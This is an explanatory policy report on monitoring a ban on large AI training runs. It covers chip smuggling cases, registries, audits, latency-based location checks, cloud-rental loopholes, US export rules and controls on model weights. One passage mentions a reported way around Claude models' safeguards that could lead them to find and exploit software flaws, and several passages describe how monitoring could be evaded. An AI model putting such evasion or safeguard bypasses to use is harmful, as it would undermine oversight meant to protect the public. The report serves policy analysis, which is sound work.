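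US officials suspect that some of the missing chips went to China. Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had visited more of the company's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Nvidia has not said how many chips were in those warehouses.

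The dispute became a scandal in November 2026. According to Grunewald, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a senior Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of being a Chinese spy. He resigned on 12 November. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) notes that the agency could not independently confirm the reports about his affairs. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left Firm In 2025* (2026) reports the company's statement that the executive, Alice Huang (no relation), left in 2025 and has no current role. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The spying and the smuggling both remain allegations.

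The imports and the first audit are much better established than what happened to the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most were newer models. They could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 26 days. A year after the audit, the public evidence on their location still consists mostly of statements from the company that sold them.

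### Chips ordered under another company's name

A company can also get around the controls without buying Nvidia's chips. The Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly used front companies to order AI chips from TSMC. TSMC said in 2024 that it had alerted the US government to a possible breach, and CNAS reported in 2025 that TSMC was under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei.

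If the allegations are correct, the deception took place before the chips existed. TSMC knew what it had made and which customer had ordered it, but the customer was a front. A system that tracks Nvidia's chips from the point of sale would not have covered these chips. To cover them, tracking would have to start at the factory, and somebody would have to check who really placed each order.

### A chip registry

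CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department require a notice for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. With a record for each chip, these notices would amount to a registry, which could work like this:

1. The factory registers each chip's serial number and the public code that matches its secret key.
2. Before shipment, the seller records the buyer, the end user and the address where the chip will run.
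3. Anyone who resells or moves the chip files a notice, and the new holder confirms that it has arrived.
4. If the second notice does not come, the registry asks both parties where the chip is.
5. When a chip breaks, the owner keeps it until an inspector has seen it or a certified recycler has destroyed it.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however many times it changes hands. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* focuses on the chips' journey and proposes certifying distributors, requiring them to use approved shipping firms, tagging chips at the point of sale, and replacing paper waybills with digital ones.

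A registry would make an unexplained chip a violation in itself, as an unreported fermenter was in Iraq. But it would contain only what people report, and a front company can file notices that appear to be in order. It would also need a baseline inventory of existing chips, because covering only new sales would miss the millions already in use, including the 4.5 million that researchers have not traced to an owner.

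### Random audits

An auditor can test the registry without counting every chip by picking serial numbers at random from an owner's entries and asking to see those chips the same day. If 5% of the chips are gone, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. In the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia at first could not find 37% of the chips, a random sample of ten would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

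Small diversions are much harder to catch this way. If an owner of 100,000 chips has removed 16, the most that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities, auditors would have to check about 17,000 chips to have the same 95% chance of detecting the diversion.

As the hair dryer example suggests, checking the serial number on a label is not enough. The auditor should have each chip switched on and use its key to verify its identity. Visits should also be unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can borrow chips or bring some back for the day. Video calls would be cheaper, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could stage them or fake them with AI. They recommend on-site visits mainly for high-risk exports because the visits are labour-intensive.

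### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification can also work over the internet, by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. This is the leading alternative to satellite positioning. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning is a poor choice because the signals often can't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

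A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and notes how much time has passed. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time puts a limit on the distance:

**maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2**

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 300 km there and back, so the chip is at most 150 km away.

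Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur. If it replies to a landmark server there within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. A smuggler with the chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, could delay the reply but couldn't make it arrive in less than about 17 milliseconds.

The limit is usually much larger than the true distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. A chip 100 km away might take 3 milliseconds to reply, which only shows that it is within 450 km. That would be enough to rule out China if the landmark were in Kuala Lumpur, but a 450 km circle around Hanoi includes part of southern China. Replies to several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside every circle. The method can often confirm that a chip is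 in the right country, but it can't identify the building.

The most serious form of tampering is stealing the key. If a smuggler extracts it from a chip and copies it to a computer in Malaysia, that computer can respond on time while the chip is used in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by their measurable physical features instead, so there would be no key to steal.

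A simpler way to cheat is to stop chips from responding. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method reveals little about chips in transit or storage, and the chips Nvidia says it found in Megaspeed's warehouses would probably not have responded either. Chips also stop responding because of repairs and network faults. If a monitor tracked a million chips and 2% did not respond in a given week, it would have 20,000 to explain. It could not visit them all, but it could prioritize an address where 5,000 chips had stopped responding at the same time. It would have to act quickly, because a cluster cut off from the internet can still train a model.

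In more than 10 million scenarios simulated by CSET, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up leads from the timing checks, and it cautions that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It also recommends that an independent body run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest like the one in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia was checking on its own customer.

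An international agreement would need an operator that China also trusted. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the Chinese cyber regulator's complaint about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's H20 chips. A treaty might reduce this distrust if both sides could examine the software and both countries' chips had to respond to location checks.

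### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would turn some of these ideas into law. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines that version.

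Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, meaning some way to check whether anyone has diverted them. The department could choose timing checks or only periodic on-site audits. Companies would have to report when a mechanism could not rule out diversion, including when there was evidence of tampering. The department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and could then take up to two more to require them.

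Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that the committee doubled the original 180-day deadline for the first mechanisms. The bill also allows the department to record every exported chip's location and end user, but does not require it to. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a later treaty. The lack of a requirement is probably the bill's most important gap for an international monitor, because a timing check is of little use without a record of where the chip should be.

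The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia may privately disagree. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" when technical safeguards came up. The magazine published the interview on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

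Foster's account is plausible. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software for location checks is "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already run on H100s. Nvidia also announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But a prototype on a cooperative customer's chips is far from a system that can withstand smugglers, so the association's word "untested" is fair on that point.

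The act was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes and whose final text was due that month. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

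### What perfect custody would prove

A critique in Tech Policy Press argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location is informative only in context. The second objection would apply even if tracking worked perfectly.

Suppose every AI chip in the world had an accurate registry entry, nobody could steal a key, and every chip responded on time each day. A monitor could find every large cluster and tell that a university with 1,000 chips had no others hidden. Smuggling on the scale of the Super Micro case would show up within days. An inspector would know which buildings to visit and how many chips to expect there.

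The monitor still would not know what the chips were computing. If an operator switched some of them to a forbidden training run, location checks would continue to show every chip in the right place.

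## Training on hardware that breaks no trade rule

Many of the chips that could carry out a forbidden training run were never sold illegally. An operator could use chips installed before the ban, bought under an export licence, made in its own country, or rented abroad over the internet. Somebody holds a record in each case, but the record contains no trade violation.

### Chips installed before the agreement

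Millions of chips would already be running when any agreement began. If 1% of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted were as fast as an H100, those 200,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Nothing unusual would appear in customs data, because the chips would all have arrived before monitoring began.

The chip companies still have their invoices, and the owners list the chips in their accounts. These records can show how many chips a company bought, but they may not cover breakages or private resales. An international monitor would have no right to see them unless the agreement provided one. Until the monitor had a verified baseline, like the one UNSCOM built in Iraq, it could use notices of new sales only to track how fast the stock was growing.

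Halting all chip sales would not help much in the short term, because most chips last several years and better algorithms keep making them more useful.

### Chips sold under licence

Until January 2026, American officials reviewed applications to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China with a presumption of denial. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, then replaced the presumption with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

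Several of the conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026) protect American buyers. The sales must not divert factory capacity from chips meant for the United States, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American users. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

None of these conditions limits the size of a training run. If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s to American users, it could sell up to 200,000 to China, again enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. The Commerce Department would hold the licence applications, Nvidia the invoices, and the Chinese buyers the records of who used the chips. A monitor with the applications and invoices would know the seller, the buyer and the quantity, which is the most that goods monitoring can provide about a sale. The usage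 records are closer to what enforcing a training ban requires, but they belong to the companies being monitored.

A government could add a limit on training to its licences. It would then have to take the buyer's word that the limit was being followed, unless China let inspectors into the data centres.

### Chips made at home

If a Chinese company buys Huawei's AI chips from a Chinese factory, no foreign government receives a notice of the sale. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei can make vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. A 910C has about 80% of the arithmetic speed of an H100, so at the planned rate, one month's output could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about ten weeks.

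Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, know how many silicon wafers they process, how many working chips come out and who receives them. The Chinese government could demand this information, but an outside monitor would need China's agreement to get it.

The factories still depend on foreign goods, which do leave trade records. SMIC has used older lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print circuits on its wafers, because the Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. The older machines need more steps to make the same chip, which raises costs and produces more defects. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is another bottleneck, because Korean and American companies make most of it and the United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024.

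A monitor can use the supply of memory to estimate a rough ceiling on chip production. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so if China had 4 million stacks from imports and its own factories, it could make at most 500,000 of these chips. The estimate gets less reliable as more of the memory comes from Chinese factories. Chipmaking machines are a worse guide, because a factory can use them for phone chips as well as AI chips.

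A proposal in the US Senate would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Such restrictions might slow chip production, but they would also push China to make its own chipmaking machines, leaving a monitor fewer imports to count.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

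Renting chips requires no shipment to the developer. A developer in Beijing can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, upload its training data and software, and train a model on the chips there. The Malaysian company imported the chips lawfully, and the developer never possesses them.

American export law developed around the movement of goods, and it covers shipments of hardware and transfers of software, including downloads. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes how BIS applied this law to cloud computing. BIS advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. It also took the view that a foreigner could remotely use software on an American server without an export taking place, provided that the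 foreigner could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

This reading made sense when the main worry was that a foreign army might obtain a computer or copy a program, since a remote customer does neither. But someone who wants to train a model wants the chip for its computation, which the law left uncontrolled.

Since November 2023, a Chinese company has needed an American licence to have advanced chips shipped even to a subsidiary in another country, but that subsidiary could rent the same chips from a local data centre without one. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that BIS restated the licence requirement in May 2026 because companies were confused about whether it still applied.

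Chinese companies took advantage of this. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Megaspeed was one of the firms renting out such capacity. Some customers carried their data in by hand instead of sending it over a network. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their luggage. A customs officer who opened the suitcases would have found ordinary hard drives. The engineers used the data on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

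The draft treaty would forbid a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but renting the chips for one would cost only about $1.4 million. This assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour and about 29,000 chip-days on H100s running at 40% of their peak performance. A payment of that size would hardly stand out in a large technology company's accounts.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export law to rented chips. He argued that controls on physical exports left China free to use American chips through the cloud. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it has not become law.

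The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access, as it already controls exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. The department could then require a licence for the rental itself, without having to attach a condition to any shipment. This matters most for chips already abroad, since their owner may not need to import anything else to serve a Chinese developer.

### The rule of November 2026

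The Commerce Department acted before the Senate, releasing an interim final rule on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for artificial intelligence.

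The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* still regulates chips and does not directly regulate rental contracts. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials decide applications case by case.

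In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. The rule also requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Tang says that, in effect, overseas data centres that serve companies in the embargoed countries must identify their end users.

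"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Perkins Coie equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which puts the threshold at about 760 chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers anyone renting enough chips for one of today's largest runs. But the same chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 38 days, so a Chinese developer could stay below the rule's threshold and still exceed the draft treaty's limit.

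The rule also covers data centres that change customers. Suppose a Malaysian company imports 5,000 chips for local banks, and a year later rents 2,000 of them to a developer in Shanghai. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this change of use needs a licence, even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original export. In effect, the rule treats the new use as a transfer, although the chips have not moved.

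Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on a growing cloud company that wants next year's chips, but it would have much less effect on an owner that already has all the chips it needs for a forbidden run.

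| How a Shanghai developer gets the use of 2,000 H100s | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A seller ships them to Shanghai | Licence | Licence |
| A seller ships them to the developer's Malaysian subsidiary | Licence | Licence |
| The developer rents them from a Malaysian company | No licence | Licence for supplying the chips or changing their use |
| The developer rents 700 from a data centre that has no other such customers | No licence | No licence for the rental |

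The rule also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The department considers these five countries more likely than most to be used for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed, which must happen monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The department can add countries to the list, and it threatens penalties such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

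The rule also makes it harder for chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad if their country faces a licence requirement. Factories must presume that certain advanced designs are restricted data-centre chips, and the rule leaves these designers fewer ways to prove otherwise. This could help prevent another case like Huawei's alleged use of front companies to order chips from TSMC, but it does not affect chips that Huawei orders from a factory in China.

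### Reactions to the rule

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to protect relations with China (Tang). An international monitor that relied on American licensing records would be exposed to the same political calculations.

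In Southeast Asia, the concern was investment. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion for data centres since 2021, and its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Singapore said it did not condone companies using their ties to it to break other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Garekar (2026) warns in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data centre boom.

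Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises the industry, calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, which matters to companies that relied on the 2009 advice. The firm also advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up computing power across sites. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A company with several sites may therefore have to count their combined computing power, and Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

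The definition also matters for catching evasion. A developer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies. The 7,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks if the developer could get the sites to work together efficiently. Each company would see one customer below the threshold. Regulators might argue that the developer had linked the sites itself, but they would first have to find out that all ten companies had the same customer.

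### What a list of customers adds

Identifying a cloud company's customers is still mostly goods monitoring, applied to a service instead of an item. It involves finding out which company is paying, who owns it and whether it is acting for somebody else, as a sanctions panel does. It also has the same weaknesses, since a front company can rent chips as easily as buy them, and it has no warehouse for an auditor to visit.

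Rental records can clear far more people than purchase records can, because they usually include time. A sales invoice can give the number of chips and their peak speed, while a cloud bill adds how many hours the customer had them. A university that buys 500 H100s could exceed 10^24 FLOP within the year, so its purchase rules out very little. If it rents 500 for a week and has no other chips, it can't have exceeded 10^24 FLOP, even at full 8-bit speed.

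A large customer's rental bill doesn't show whether the customer trained a forbidden model. Suppose a developer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40% of their peak, the chips could perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the draft treaty's limit. The bill would list the same customer name, number of chip-hours and price of about $5.8 million whether the developer used the chips to train a forbidden model or to answer users' questions.

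The November rule covers both training and running advanced models, because it is meant to keep Chinese companies away from computing power they could use for either. It also applies only to companies from the listed countries. A French or American developer could rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia for a run that a treaty would ban, and the rule would not require a licence to serve that developer. A monitor enforcing a training ban would need records on every large customer, whatever its nationality, and would need them from Chinese cloud companies as well as those that use American chips.

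In one case, the rule does depend on what the chips are doing. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 chips under this exemption and train a language model on them instead. Even after correctly identifying its customer, the cloud company would have to check what the chips were running to discover that the exemption did not apply.

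## Transfers of model weights and technical data

A developer in Beijing who trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia can download the weights when the job ends. The download is an intangible transfer, because it passes on software, data or know-how without shipping a physical item. It does not go through customs, and the data centre bills the customer for the same number of chip-hours whether or not they download the weights.

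Model weights matter to a training ban because a developer who obtains a powerful model's weights can train it further instead of starting from scratch. The remaining training may be too small to attract attention.

### Four ways to share a model

Sending a model's weights transfers the model itself. A recipient who also has a description of the model's design can run it or train it further without contacting the sender again.

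Code and know-how save a recipient less computation than model weights do. A recipient with good training software and advice on preparing data still has to do the whole training run, though better methods may reduce the number of chips needed.

An owner can also let users query a model over the internet. The weights stay on the owner's servers, users see only the answers, and the owner can close a user's account at any time.

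If the owner publishes the weights openly, anyone can download them, and the owner can't get them back.

Queries can still transfer some of a model's capabilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the American AI company Anthropic has often warned about foreign laboratories, such as DeepSeek, sending its models huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. But a developer who copies a model this way must do a training run, while someone with the weights can use them at once.

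### Why border checks miss weights

A 1-terabyte file is 8,000 gigabits, so a link that carries 10 gigabits a second transfers it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Leading models are somewhat larger than that. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, by the Chinese journalist 荣 (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and three other Chinese models have more than 2 trillion each. Stored at one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 21 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. It would also fit on one portable drive, so the engineers who flew to Malaysia with 60 drives of training data could have carried a finished model home the same way. If the sender encrypts the file, a network operator sees only a large transfer, which could be a backup.

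Copying model weights also leaves the originals in place, so an auditor who visits a laboratory after a theft will find every file where it should be. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, by contrast, it could notice that 50,000 chips were missing. A material balance like UNSCOM's can't work for something that anyone can duplicate.

Weights have leaked before. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on a public message board. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both leaks were discovered because the weights appeared in public, but a government that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

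### Starting from a finished run

The smallest LLaMA model took about 82,000 chip-hours to train. Researchers at Stanford then trained it to follow instructions in 24 chip-hours (eight chips for three hours). The extra training made the model easier to use but probably not much more capable.

DeepSeek's work shows that later training can make a model more capable as well as more convenient to use. The company reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its base model, V3, and another 147,000, or about 5% as many, to turn it into R1, which was far better at mathematics and programming. The second stage took less than two weeks on 512 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, it used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with Scher and colleagues' estimate of roughly 4 × 10^24 for R1 as a whole.

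For a larger model, the same 5% would reduce a training run from 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer would need 5,000 H100s instead of 100,000 for 29 days. The reduction is smaller if the original developer used much of its computing power on the later rounds, but someone who steals the final weights can skip those rounds too.

A ban therefore has to specify whether a training run's total includes the FLOP used to produce its starting weights. California's SB 53 counts both the original training and later modifications. Under the European Commission's looser test, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. If a ban counts only new FLOP, a developer could legally build on a leaked model that it would not have been allowed to train. If a ban counts all of it, even one day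 of further training on eight chips could be a violation that neither purchases nor electricity use would reveal.

Running a stolen model also takes little hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need at least 20 H100s if each weight is stored in one byte, or at least ten if each is stored in half a byte. Ten is within the 16 chips that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

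### Emails, conversations and encryption

American export law already covers some transfers of this kind. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the statutory definition of technology, which includes information "in tangible or intangible form" that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An engineer in California can export controlled chip designs by emailing them to Munich or by explaining them to a visiting German colleague. Lawyers call the second case a "deemed export", because the law treats a release of technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country.

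Controls on intangible transfers faced their hardest test in the 1990s, when the United States tried to keep strong encryption software, which it classed as a munition, from spreading abroad. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. In 1994, the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing encryption code, but not a floppy disk with the same code. Others used this difference to export the code of a later version of PGP as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program.

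The controls had some effect on ordinary products. American companies sold software with weaker encryption abroad, and in 1995 a French researcher broke the encryption of Netscape's international browser in eight days. But foreign programmers could write their own encryption, and a 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, also challenged the government in court, arguing that having to get a licence first violated the right to free speech. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but then withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case. In January 2000, the government relaxed the rules, lifting most restrictions on published source code.

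Model weights should be easier to control than encryption software was, as long as nobody has leaked them. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but nobody can produce the weights of a leading model without a training run. Exporting the weights as a printed book, as was done with encryption code, would not work either, since 1.6 trillion weights at 1,000 to a page would fill 1.6 billion pages. Once leaked, weights are as hard to control as encryption software, because both can spread in minutes.

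### The January 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued its "AI diffusion" rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added the weights of certain models to the American export control list. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes how the controls on weights would have worked.

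The rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence. Companies from the United States' 18 closest partners could receive them without one if they certified how they would use the weights and stored them under set standards for cybersecurity and staff vetting. For companies from other countries, officials would deny licences by default. The rule also covered weights that a foreign developer had produced on chips subject to American export law, including modified versions of existing models.

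Open models were exempt whatever their size, and BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time. Closed models less powerful than the best open model were also exempt, because controlling them would have achieved little.

BIS also saw that a customer could use a cloud company to get around the rule. A foreign firm's American subsidiary might rent chips in the United States, train a controlled model and receive the weights without any visible export. In the rule, BIS told cloud companies to treat this as a warning sign.

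Compute thresholds are awkward for an export control because a licensing officer can't tell from a model's weights how much computing produced them. The officer can count the weights, but two models of the same size may have used very different amounts of computing in training. The officer would have to trust the developer's figure or examine its training records, which means monitoring an activity.

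On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it, so BIS never found out how well the rule worked. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department said that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

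A year later, the same department went much further. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and covered people who only sent the models questions.

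Mayer Brown reports that another American company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. This could reportedly have let users make the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also present in other models. It could not block foreigners alone at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June, the department let listed trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The controls remained for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

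The department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of deal. Just Security says that such letters are fairly common for chip sales to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to.

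The main legal objection is that answering a question does not export the model. Under the regulations, an export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that a mere chance to see technology was not a release. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS had also told cloud companies since 2009 that remote access was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would hardly be necessary if the Commerce Department already had the power to control remote access.

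The department could reply that distillation lets users extract the technology from the answers. Harvard Law Review describes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as a close parallel. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an individual answer might count as technology if it helped someone develop a controlled item. But the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help produce.

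The letter also relied on rules about foreign military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for applying those rules to every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

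The objectors seem to have the better argument under existing regulations. Their argument is much weaker for the weights themselves, which probably count as technology, according to the Harvard Law Review. An Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights would therefore be in a different legal position from a customer who types a question.

The case also showed how quickly an owner can withdraw a model that users can only query. On the day the letter arrived, Anthropic announced that it was shutting off access, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights.

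### China's draft of October 2026

China took a narrower view of what counts as an export. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November.

Under the draft, as 荣 describes it, a large model would be restricted if it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. The number of weights is the easiest of these to check from the file. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that China would also ban exports of models trained on what it classes as "core data", and restrict those trained on "important data" whatever their size.

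*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a Xinhua report, quotes a ministry spokesperson on how to apply the rules. The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would be an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface would not. A Chinese company that installed the model on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

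The draft would also exempt technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers. Although DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks among the top ten, 荣 expects it to be exempt because anyone can already download its weights. New open releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the spokesperson said would be issued almost as soon as the company applied.

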